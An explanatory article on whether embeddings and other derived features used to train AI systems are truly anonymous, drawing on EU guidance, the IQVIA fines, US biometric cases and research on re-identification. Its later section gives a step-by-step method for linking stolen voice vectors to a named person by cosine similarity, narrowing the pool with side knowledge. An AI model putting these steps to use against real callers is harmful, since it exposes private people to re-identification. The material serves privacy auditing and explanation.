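# Claims that AI training data is anonymous, and how attacks and privacy audits test them

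## What a claim of anonymity says, and what could support it

Companies use material that people produce, such as phone calls, messages, photographs and medical notes, to train AI systems. Many say that their software first turns this material into numbers, that they train only on the numbers, and that the numbers identify no one. If this is true, a leak would expose nobody, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the numbers. If it is false, the company may hold, share and lose personal information about people who believe it has none.

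Derived features are numbers that software computes from raw data and that a developer keeps or uses in place of that data. Some are simple measurements, such as the average pitch of a voice. Others are embeddings, also called vectors. Each embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent an input such as a text, a voice or a face. Training makes the network produce similar lists for similar inputs, so a computer can search and compare embeddings without using the originals.

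### One phone call, from recording to model

Suppose a customer calls a telecommunications company to dispute a bill, and the company records the call. Several versions of that call may then exist at once.

| Stage | What the company keeps | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The voice, the words, any names spoken, background sounds | Staff with storage access, the cloud host, anyone who breaks in |
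| Transcript | The words, often with names and account numbers masked | The same people, plus outside services that clean or rewrite the text |
| Speaker embedding | A few hundred numbers describing the voice | Whoever runs the voice software or holds its stored output |
| Text embedding | Hundreds or thousands of numbers representing a passage | The company and its database host; an outside embedding service also sees the text |
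| Feature table | The numbers, with labels such as speaker role or file identifier | Data scientists, the database host, partners who receive a copy |
| Trained model | Weights, the numbers that training adjusts | The company and its host, or everyone if the company publishes the model |
| Model outputs | Answers, sometimes with probabilities, and logs of them | Every user who can put a question to the model |

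*Call2Instruct* (Echeverria, de Oliveira and Federson, 2026) describes a working pipeline of this sort, run on more than 3,000 customer calls from the telecommunications sector. The recordings were stored in Amazon's cloud. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed them, and a cleaning step replaced personal details with placeholders. ChatGPT rewrote each customer's request as a short, direct question. Another OpenAI model then turned every request and every agent's reply into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and a search over those embeddings matched requests with suitable replies. The researchers then used Lamini's cloud platform to train Llama 2, an existing language model, on the resulting pairs so that it could answer customers' questions. So three outside companies, Amazon, OpenAI and Lamini, handled the calls or text derived from them.

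The masking step can miss names because callers speak informally and speech recognition makes mistakes, and a filter that looks for names may not catch one that the software has misspelled. Even perfect masking leaves in the other details of a caller's story. Some listeners could identify a caller who mentions a small village, a recent operation and a job at the local school.

How the pipeline stored its embeddings matters more. Each database entry held the vector, the passage of text, the speaker's role and the identifier of the original audio file. Anyone with both the database and the recordings could use that identifier to go from a vector to the caller's voice in one step.

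*Call2Instruct* did not need speaker embeddings because its recordings already kept customer and agent on separate channels. When the voices share a channel, software has to work out who spoke when. *DiariZen Explained* (2026), a tutorial on an open-source tool that does this, shows the tool computing a 256-number speaker embedding for each speaker in each stretch of audio and comparing the embeddings. A pipeline can therefore produce speaker embeddings even if its builders never set out to identify callers.

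Other systems compute speaker embeddings to recognize someone. Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, describes an automated phone agent that has to tell the customer from a relative or a television in the background. The agent takes an embedding from the first 15 seconds of the call and compares each later utterance with it. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), a language model receives the speaker embedding alongside the transcript, so it can recognize a returning speaker and connect the new remark with what that person said earlier.

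These voice vectors are far from perfect at identifying speakers, and how much they reveal depends heavily on how much speech went into them. On clips shorter than a second, the best model in Gautam's controlled test had an equal error rate of about 29%, meaning that when it was set to make both kinds of mistake equally often, it accepted 29% of the wrong speakers and rejected 29% of the right ones. The usual rate for recordings of several seconds is 1–2%.

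### Why a vector looks anonymous

In *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (The Gradient, 2024), Jack Morris describes a software engineer who stores customer documents as embeddings. The database contains rows of random-seeming numbers, with no names or other words, and no single number has a meaning the engineer could look up. The engineer could naturally conclude that the company has sent nothing private to the database provider.

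The conclusion does not follow, because the right software may recover information from a format that people cannot read. A photograph opened in a text editor also looks like gibberish, but an image viewer can display it. Embeddings are useful because they preserve much of the information in their inputs. The phone agent, for example, can use voice vectors only because two calls from the same customer produce similar ones.

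An embedding can be large enough to hold all the text it was made from. Morris gives the example of a sentence of 32 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 25 English words. A typical embedding of it has 768 numbers and takes up about 3 kilobytes, far more than the sentence needs. Only an experiment can show whether anyone can recover the text, but the vector's small size is no reason to assume that the text was lost.

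### Pseudonymous, anonymous, and against whom

Data is pseudonymous when someone has removed the names or replaced them with codes but additional information can still tie the data to a person. The database entries in *Call2Instruct* are pseudonymous because the audio file identifier works as such a code. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said when it adopted guidelines on pseudonymization that pseudonymized data is still personal data (EDPB, 2025).

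Data is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Under the legal test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the likelihood of identification must be insignificant. This does not require zero risk, but it requires much more than removing names. The same data can also be anonymous for one holder but not for another.

That last point is why a claim of anonymity needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker holds, can query and already knows. In the disputed phone bill example, a thief who steals only the text embeddings has numbers and perhaps access to the public model that made them. An employee may have the numbers and the audio archive. A former spouse may have no access to the company's systems, but knows the caller's voice and the week of the dispute, and can put questions to the company's chatbot. The claim that the data is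 anonymous might be true against one of these people and plainly false against another. The EDPB's list of people who might matter is similar, and includes rogue employees, friends and neighbors, unethical companies and cybercriminals.

*ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a scheme for classifying privacy attacks, adds a question that developers easily overlook, namely whether the protection holds for every individual or only with some probability across individuals. The same table may hide a caller with a common accent and an ordinary complaint but expose one with a rare speech disorder.

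### Stored features and trained models

Claims of anonymity often fail to distinguish between a feature table and a trained model. The table has a row for each call, whereas the model has only weights, each shifted a little in response to many calls, so the two are open to different attacks.

Someone who holds the feature table can try linkage, which means matching a row to other data about the same person. For example, the attacker might compute a voice embedding from a podcast with a named speaker and look for the nearest vector in the table, without reconstructing any recording. The attacker can also try embedding inversion, which reconstructs the original input, or its content, from the vector. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) lists inversion among the existing threats to vector databases and notes that the reconstructed material is often close in meaning to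 the original.

The typical attack on a model is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record or person was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, as in a medical study of patients with a rare disease, an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). An attacker with "white-box" access knows the model's architecture and weights, while one with "black-box" access can only send queries and read the answers. Most published membership attacks need only black-box access, so a company can't rule them out by keeping its weights secret. Membership inference can also work against published statistics, but if the attacker already has a table with a row per person, finding someone's row is linkage.

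Attribute inference, which means deducing an undisclosed property of a person, works on both datasets and models. Voice embeddings carry information about language and gender along with identity, so a table of them can reveal either attribute even if it has no column for it. An attacker who knows part of a person's record can also use a model's behavior to fill in a missing sensitive field. The distinction between attacks on datasets and attacks on models also blurs because some attacks, described by NIST, reconstruct training examples from a model. This can happen because neural networks memorize some of their training data.

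Evidence about one object is therefore little help in judging the other. The model still holds whatever it memorized after the company deletes the feature table, and the table remains just as exposed if the company trains the model with strong protection. Even differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record or person can change the result of a computation, does not protect the raw data when used in its common "central" form. In this form, a trusted party holds the data and adds noise to what it releases. NIST notes in an explanation of threat models that this approach assumes nobody can hack the server.

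A model does inherit a privacy guarantee in one case, when the developer adds enough noise to the features themselves to meet the definition of differential privacy and trains the model only on those noisy features.

### Four kinds of support for a claim

What developers offer in support of anonymity ranges from a sentence on a website to a mathematical proof.

The weakest kind of claim is asserted anonymization, a statement such as "we train only on anonymized data" made without a proof or test that others can check. It shows what the company is willing to say publicly and perhaps gives a regulator something to hold the company to, but it provides no information about the data, even when it uses technical terms. In announcing guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, NIST mentions that a software vendor may guarantee that re-identification is impossible. The guidelines exist because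 buyers need help working out what such promises mean.

A description of the process is more useful. Suppose the company explains that it deletes the audio after 30 days, masks names, and keeps two embeddings per call. An outsider then knows what an attacker would find and can design a test. Sometimes the description alone is enough to disprove the claim, for example when it reveals that file identifiers are stored next to the embeddings. But it cannot show that the process worked. The masking may have missed names, and the embeddings may be enough to identify the caller anyway.

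A failed attack is the first kind of support that comes from a test. Someone tries a linkage, inversion or inference attack and reports doing no better than guessing. This is evidence about only one attacker, with one method, one budget and one view of the data. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) re-examines a series of privacy tests on language models divided between a user's device and a remote server, and sorts the claims into five states. A breach means that a working attack got more than the agreed threshold allowed. Non-detection means that a working attack stayed below it. A claim is undetermined if tests were missing or failed their own checks, invalid if a defect made the score measure something else, and out of scope if someone applied the result to a stronger attacker or a different set-up. A developer's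 report that "our attack failed" could fall into any of these states except breach.

So the reader has to ask whether the attack could have succeeded at all, for example by checking whether it worked on unprotected data. In one set of experiments that Politis and Pappas reviewed, only 4 of the 24 required tests passed the checks meant to establish this. Those four still exposed leaks, and one sound attack that succeeds is enough to refute a claim of privacy, although no number of failed attacks can prove one.

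An average across many people can also hide a complete loss of privacy for one of them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defense that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and fully protects everyone else. Measured across a large enough population, this defense looks excellent. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr also attacked five proposed defenses with methods adapted to each, focusing on the most vulnerable records, and found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation had suggested.

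A proof avoids the need to guess what attackers will try. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a record from the output of a computation, whatever they already know and whatever method they use, including methods not yet invented. The reader still has to check the proof's assumptions, including which output it covers and what unit it protects. If the unit is a single call, a customer who called twelve times gets weaker protection than the stated figure, which applies to one call. The output can also still reveal facts about the group, such as the share of callers with a certain characteristic.

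The limit may also be so loose that it guarantees almost nothing, though the method can still protect data in practice. Aerni and colleagues tuned a differentially private training method for accuracy until its formal guarantee was meaningless, and it still resisted their attacks better than all five defenses that had no proof, at similar accuracy. But this result shows only that those attacks failed, so a developer who cites it should not call it a proof.

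A proof about an algorithm may not hold for the program a company runs. NIST warns in *Differential Privacy Bugs and Why They're Hard to Find* that turning the algorithm into code can introduce errors that destroy the protection. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that affected the promised guarantees. Some programs underestimated how much one person's data could change a result, so they added too little noise. In others, private data influenced steps that were supposed to be independent of it.

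This is why the strongest support is an audited guarantee, which combines a mathematically stated limit on privacy loss with the reported result of an attack on the actual implementation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) gives such audits two purposes: to check that the theoretical guarantee holds in practice and to estimate how much leaks. As with any failed attack, when an audit finds nothing wrong, a better one still might. But the audit only has to detect where the program departs from the proof, because the proof already covers attacks nobody has thought of.

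## How regulators and courts test the claim

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody likely to obtain it could identify the people in it. A company that says "we did not identify anyone" is describing only its own conduct, so its statement does not show that the data is anonymous. The statement could be true even if a curious employee or a thief could use the data to identify thousands of people.

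### What it means to identify someone

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft anonymization guidelines for public consultation. They update a 2014 opinion and explain in detail when a person counts as identifiable.

Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently, and it doesn't require their names. The EDPB gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. That description identifies the person. In another example, several websites send an advertising company codes derived from visitors' devices, without names or email addresses. The company still identifies the visitors, because it uses the codes to follow each one between sites and choose which adverts to show. By the same reasoning, a phone agent that recognizes a returning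 caller from a voice embedding has identified the caller, even without the caller's name.

The law counts only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. A method may fall outside the test if it is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labor. But the EDPB gives a legal ban little weight if nobody enforces it, if breaking it is profitable, or if the people concerned have ignored such bans before. It does not count a ban in a contract as a legal prohibition, though such a ban can support technical protections. So a developer who sends a feature table to partners can't make it anonymous by having them sign a promise not to re-identify anyone.

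The EDPB also cautions against relying on a data holder's lack of motivation to identify people. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident or because an outside authority demands it. A company's claim that it has no interest in its callers' identities is therefore weak evidence that its data is anonymous.

Whether data counts as anonymous can also change over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier by running the techniques and gathering scattered public information. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, data that was once anonymous becomes personal again, and whoever controls its use is accountable for what happens to it from then on.

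### The same data in different hands

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected that the Board had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

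The Court accepted that coded data is not automatically personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte because, as the EDPB explains, the duty to disclose recipients applies when an organization collects the data. The comments were personal data for the Board then, so whether Deloitte could later identify anyone from them was irrelevant.

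The EDPB's draft sets two further limits for companies that rely on the ruling. One is that when a business processes data on behalf of another, the assessor has to use the perspective of the business giving the instructions. In the disputed phone bill example, the telecommunications company can trace each embedding to a recording, so the embeddings are also personal data for the cloud host that stores them on its behalf, even if the host cannot trace them itself. A research institute that receives a copy and decides independently how to use it would be judged by its own means of tracing the embeddings.

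The other limit is that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may well be able to identify people from it, the data becomes personal for the holder too. This matters for developers who publish their features, because they can't know who will download them.

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to write the holder-by-holder approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data through the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to EU digital law. Another provision, Article 41a, would have let the Commission specify when replacing names with codes takes data outside the GDPR.

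The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, rejected both ideas. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported on a leaked draft dated February 20, 2026, that already lacked the new definition. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, a June 2026 blog post from Truth on the Market, says that the Council deleted both provisions and that the proposal was moving to the European Parliament. The proposed definition had therefore not become law, and the existing one, as the Court interprets it, still applied.

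Commentators disagree about whether the deletion was wise. Truth on the Market had supported both provisions, and objects to letting the body that enforces the law decide its scope. The digital rights network EDRi says the deletion preserves a core safeguard. But in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), it warns that a new explanatory passage in the Council's draft could encourage an overly broad interpretation.

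### No Record Isolation, No Linkage, No Inference

The EDPB sets three criteria that engineers can use to check whether data meets the legal test for anonymity. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous.

**No Record Isolation** requires that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to a single person. A record means everything in the dataset known to relate to the same person, even if spread over many rows. If a customer calls twelve times under one code, the twelve calls form one record. The EDPB notes that larger records are more likely to be unique. A speaker embedding has hundreds of precise numbers, so two people would hardly ever share one exactly, and a table of embeddings would almost certainly fail this criterion.

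**No Linkage** concerns whether someone can match a record to other information about the same person. Data is likely to pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information from other contexts. Opinion survey answers without demographic details might pass, as might measurements of a bodily state that varies over time and that many patients share. Voice recordings are a much harder case because the same voice also appears in voicemails, videos and other companies' recordings. Making values less accurate may not prevent linkage. The EDPB warns that it is difficult to tell whether the inaccuracies are large enough, because noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways.

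**No Inference** requires that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion. A specific conclusion is about a single identified or identifiable person. A meaningful one must be able to affect that person's rights and interests, and must depend on the data rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population.

A bank might learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and turn down a new applicant for that reason. The applicant was never in the records, so the conclusion rests on a general pattern and does not violate the criterion. But if location data shows a phone in one house every night and one office every weekday, anyone can infer from the owner's own data where the owner lives and works. An assessor who is unsure whether a conclusion depends on a person's own data can compare what the dataset reveals with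 and without that person's record.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that five of its six engineers form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The EDPB applies the same criterion to AI models, since a user may be able to prompt a model into revealing something about a particular person. Membership inference can also meet the criterion, for example if the data came from the members of a particular club.

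An imperfect attack counts if it is accurate and reliable enough for the attacker to distinguish a person and treat that person differently. Success against one person in a large dataset can be enough, but the attacker needs some way of knowing which result to trust. In an example from the EDPB, an attack on a staff dataset correctly infers one employee's salary but does not violate the criterion, because the attacker cannot tell whose salary it got right.

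A dataset is anonymous only if every person in it is protected, so a single caller with a rare speech disorder could bring an entire feature table under the GDPR. The developer could avoid this by separating the exposed records and handling them as personal data.

### Why failing a criterion does not settle the matter

A developer can apply the criteria in two ways. In the simplified approach, it checks whether anyone at all could isolate, link or infer, without distinguishing between possible attackers. In the contextual approach, it assesses what each likely holder could obtain and do. The simplified approach is more cautious, and may lead a company to treat anonymous data as personal. In the contextual approach, an assessor who overlooks one holder's abilities may wrongly declare the data anonymous. The EDPB suggests combining them, for instance by starting with the simplified approach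 and examining particular holders only if it reveals a problem.

The simplified approach can show that data is anonymous, but critics can't use it to prove that a company holds personal data. The legal test depends on what real holders are reasonably likely to do, which the simplified approach leaves out by design.

Data that fails a criterion needs more analysis, because it may still be anonymous. A record can be unique without giving anyone a way to identify the person behind it, and linking two datasets may add nothing that identifies anyone. The EDPB's example is a medical table containing sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode. Someone might match these columns to another dataset, but if several people share the same combination, the match does not reveal which of them a diagnosis belongs to. If the other dataset adds a name or other details that narrow the choice to one person,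 the table is personal data. Otherwise, the assessor tests the combined information against the three criteria again.

The EDPB then applies the contextual approach to the same example. The research institute that holds the table lists everyone who might get it, including its own authorized staff, accidental recipients, hackers and public authorities. Linking a patient to the table requires knowing that the patient is in it. The institute keeps no list of participants and its staff never treated them, so it concludes that no likely holder would have that knowledge. A company with an archive of customer calls would struggle to make the same argument, because it knows who its customers are.

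The further analysis lets a developer defend data that fails a criterion, but the defense must rest on evidence. The EDPB tells organizations to document both the anonymization process and their tests of the result. They also need a legal basis for the anonymization itself, because it starts with personal data. They should not use words such as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if individuals are still identifiable.

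### IQVIA's million patients

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied similar tests to a large commercial database in September 2026. It fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of a multinational health data company, €7 million over records the company had described as anonymous.

The database covered about a million patients of roughly 800 family doctors. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, describes how the records reached it. The doctors all used the same practice-management software, and IQVIA commissioned an add-on that extracted patient records from it and sent them out. The doctors got their software subscriptions free, and IQVIA paid the vendor. The records went first to a temporary database. From there, one copy went to an Italian society of family doctors every six months for scientific use, and another went into IQVIA's own warehouse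 after further privacy measures. IQVIA used the warehouse for studies that pharmaceutical companies requested, and gave them the results as aggregated reports.

Each patient had a code that stayed the same over time, so IQVIA could follow a patient's diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations from year to year. The data also included the patient's sex, year of birth and location data. The prescription table listed every medicine prescribed to every enrolled patient. According to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026), an Italian news report on the decision, some of the data went back to 2001. The Garante found that this combination of data made it possible to single patients out and re-identify them by reasonable means.

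In *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, Hennis (2026) explains that IQVIA defended the data partly by saying that the patient code was a meaningless string. The Garante answered that hashing, which scrambles an identifier into a string of fixed length, makes the identifier unreadable but leaves the record as distinctive as before.

IQVIA also cited a k-anonymity assessment with a final risk value of 3, which it called a low threshold. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of certain chosen attributes appears in at least *k* records. If *k* is 3 and the attributes are sex, year of birth and area, every patient shares those details with at least two others. The Garante objected that the method covers only a subset of the attributes. For example, three women born in 1950 may live in the same area, but only one of them takes a certain pair of medicines and had an X-ray in March. A neighbor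 who knows this can pick out her record and then use the stable code to find the rest of her medical history.

Hennis reports that the Garante also held that the data was not anonymous if IQVIA was able to re-identify patients, whether or not it ever intended to. IQVIA therefore could not defend the database by showing that it had not re-identified anyone.

Some patients did not need to be re-identified, because the data still included details such as their names, tax codes and addresses. Doctors had typed these into free-text fields, the add-on had not removed them, and IQVIA had not checked what the add-on extracted. EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, a summary of the case, puts the number of directly identified patients at about 3,370, with health data for about 3,080 of them. Directly identified patients were only about 0.3% of the total, but the process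 that was supposed to remove such details had failed, and a search of the text fields might have revealed this.

IQVIA also argued that it was not the party responsible, describing itself as a technological, financial and operational partner in a project led by the doctors' society. The Garante found that IQVIA was the controller, meaning the party that decides why and how to use the data, from the moment the records left the doctors' computers. The company had chosen the add-on, paid for the software, owned the database and used it for its own business. It had also commissioned two risk assessments from a company in its own group, which the Garante treated as further evidence that IQVIA was in charge.

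Because of that finding, the Garante also rejected IQVIA's argument based on *EDPS v SRB*. It accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot re-identify anyone, but held that a company that designs the whole flow of data is not such a recipient. Many AI developers are in a similar position, since they build the software that turns recordings into features and then train on its output.

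Because the data counted as personal, IQVIA had also committed other violations: it had no adequate legal basis, had not properly informed patients, had set no retention periods, had not done the legally required risk assessment, and had inadequate security. The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days either to comply, if it wanted to keep using the data, or to let the doctors anonymize the records themselves. In setting the fine, it counted in IQVIA's favor that the company had cooperated and that doctors had stopped sending data in 2023. On the day the decision came out, IQVIA said it reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

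In May 2026, France's regulator fined another company in the group, IQVIA Operations France, €5 million, in particular for failing to respect safeguards on two health data warehouses that the regulator had authorized, according to CNIL's *Health data* (2026). ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* concludes from the decision that as long as an organization keeps the table that matches codes to people, the coded data it holds remains personal, even in parts of its systems that contain no names.

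### Voiceprints and hashes in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, so disputes over voice data often depend on narrower laws. The most important, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, requires private companies to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before collecting their biometric identifiers, and lets individuals sue. The Act lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers, alongside fingerprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry, but does not define "voiceprint". Courts have generally distinguished an ordinary recording from a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements taken from a voice that can identify the speaker.

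The word "can" matters because a company may measure voices for a purpose other than identifying people. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a case about faces, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone. Meta had computed strings of numbers from faces in photographs, including those of people who did not use Facebook. It won because the evidence showed that it could not identify those non-users from the numbers. So a company can win by arguing that identification was impossible, but it needs evidence about whether its numbers can be used to identify people.

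*Carpenter v. McDonald's* raised this question about voices. A customer alleged that an automated drive-through order-taker had collected a voiceprint. McDonald's replied that the software worked out what customers were ordering and did not identify them. In 2022 a federal court in Illinois let the central claim proceed, but said the collection of a voiceprint was far from proven. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling established only that the customer had a plausible case.

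*Delgado v. Meta* has gone further. The plaintiff alleges that Meta took voiceprints from Facebook and Messenger users without the consent that BIPA requires. In June 2026 the court denied summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. In denying it, the court did not find that Meta had collected voiceprints.

Plaintiffs brought further suits in May 2026 over voices used to train AI systems. Training on recordings does not by itself show that a company made voiceprints, because a speech model can learn to transcribe words without computing a separate embedding for each speaker. A court would need to know what the software extracted from each voice and whether the result could distinguish speakers.

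The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, rejects the claim that hashing makes data anonymous. In a 2024 post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, its technology staff explained that a hash can still identify a user. The same phone number or email address always produces the same hash under a given method, so companies can use the hash to track a person just as they would use the original. Someone can also hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

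The FTC had already raised the issue in a 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online counseling service. It alleged that the company had sent its users' hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook could match them to accounts and learn who was seeking therapy. BetterHelp settled for $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing.

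## Linking a feature vector to a person without reconstructing anything

Matching embeddings is less exact than matching the hashed email addresses in the BetterHelp case. Two calls from one customer differ in wording, mood and background noise, so their voice vectors differ too. An attacker tries to link the calls by looking for vectors that are close together, which doesn't require recovering any words or sounds from either call.

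### Matching one voice, step by step

Suppose someone has stolen the feature table in the disputed phone bill example and wants to find a particular customer's calls. The attack has four steps:

1. Get a recording of the customer speaking, such as a voicemail or a podcast.
2. Run it through the model that made the stored vectors, to get a reference vector.
3. Measure how similar the reference vector is to every vector in the table.
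4. Accept every row whose similarity is above a chosen threshold, or take only the most similar row, called the nearest neighbor.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For example, it is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The calculation is the same for speaker vectors, which have hundreds of entries. A laptop can compare one vector with a million others in seconds.

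Face and speaker embeddings suit this attack because developers train the networks that produce them to tell people apart. From examples labeled by person, the network learns to place vectors of the same person closer together than vectors of different people. The resulting vector works as an identifier regardless of why the company stores it.

The match can still fail. *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing* (2025), a study of old radio recordings, found that similarity scores for the same speaker vary widely with the recording channel and the language. A podcast in Spanish may therefore be a poor reference for identifying the same speaker in an English phone call.

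### Unique, but nameless

Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, or yes-or-no facts, because each one can halve the remaining candidates and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A vector of 192 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, has 6,144 bits. Most of these carry no information about identity, because the numbers overlap in what they measure and change from one recording to the next, but almost every vector is still unique.

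A vector's uniqueness is weak evidence that it can be linked to a person. Two calls from the same customer also produce different vectors, and every row would be unique even if the numbers were random noise. A voice vector is revealing because it stays similar across a person's recordings, much as IQVIA's stable code let the company follow a patient from year to year. To name the speaker, an attacker still needs a second source that links a similar vector to a name.

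Location data can also single people out without naming them. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, although the lower bound they could prove was only 22%. To identify one of those people, someone must already know four of that person's whereabouts and search the data for them.

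### How the size of the pool changes the result

The attacker's main problem is false matches. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly pass the threshold. Multiplying this rate by the number of people in the pool gives the expected number of false matches.

| False match rate | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 1 million | Everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 8 million |
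| One in a million | 0.001 | 1 | 8,000 |

At a false-match rate of 0.1%, an attacker searching 1,000 people gets about two matches, the right one and a wrong one. Searching a million people returns the right match and about 1,000 wrong ones. A match at this threshold provides about 10 of the 33 bits needed to pick out one person from everyone alive.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Face recognition can use a very strict threshold and still miss few true matches. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found while giving a false match in 0.1% of searches. That rate is much stricter than the 0.1% in the table because it applies to a search of the whole pool, not to each comparison. With a pool of a million, it would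 mean about one false match per billion comparisons. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, used photographs of 12.3 million people, though most were portraits taken under fairly controlled conditions.

Voices are harder to link to a person. Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, simulated an attacker who tries to match named recordings from the web to unnamed ones. They used a public network to turn each recording into 192 numbers, then compared the recordings with a trained classifier instead of cosine similarity. In tests on celebrity interviews, the attack made about one false match for every 50 true ones in 100,000 comparisons. At six million comparisons, false matches outnumbered true ones by 1.41 to 1. Even these results may overstate the attack's success, because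 the network had been trained on the same collection of interviews.

Wiepert and colleagues concluded that the risk appears small in practice, but they deliberately gave their attacker no information beyond the voices. Real attackers often know more. Suppose the stolen table covers a million customers, and a former spouse knows the week of the dispute and the caller's region. The week narrows the search to perhaps 20,000 callers, and the region narrows it to 1,000. With the same threshold as before, the expected number of false matches falls from 1,000 to one. The caller's sex or accent might then be enough to tell the true match from the false one.

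Developers sometimes publish details that narrow down who a participant could be. *CANDOR* (2026), which describes a collection of speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects articulation, considers a dataset with a single participant. If the country, condition, recruiting institution, protocol and date were named, anyone who could see the institution's patient list could identify that participant without matching voices.

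A reassuring calculation can therefore depend on assuming that the attacker knows nothing else about the speaker. *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits* (2024) judged altered recordings of 2,741 speakers sufficiently anonymous because an error rate of 4.02% would produce about 110 false matches alongside the true one. But picking one person from 111 takes only about seven bits of information, and someone who knew the speaker's sex, approximate age and home town might have most of them.

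Tests on small pools can also make an attack look better than it is. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives an example in which a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. The paper's model predicts that the method would identify only about 21% in a pool of 10,000. The model uses the average number of bits the attacker's information supplies and how unevenly people are spread between common and rare combinations. On 476 sets of results, its forecasts for pools ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points. Rules based on the number of bits alone did much worse, so the 33-bit figure is better for understanding the problem than for predicting an attack's success.

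### The Netflix ratings

An attacker can also link data to a person when nobody designed that data to identify people. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, under codes instead of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told contestants that it had removed all information identifying customers. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could usually find that subscriber's record.

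Each record was in effect a very long vector with an entry for every film, and almost all the entries were empty. Such data is called sparse. Sparse records tend to be far apart, because even people with a few popular films in common rarely have the obscure ones in common.

The attack scored every record by how well its ratings and dates agreed with what the attacker knew. It gave a film that *n* subscribers had rated a weight of 1/log(*n*), so a film with 100 ratings counted 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The attack accepted the best record only if its score beat the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This rule guards against false matches better than a fixed threshold, because a high score isn't enough if another record scores nearly as high. It also let the attack report that a person was missing from the data, which mattered because Netflix had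 released records for only about an eighth of its subscribers.

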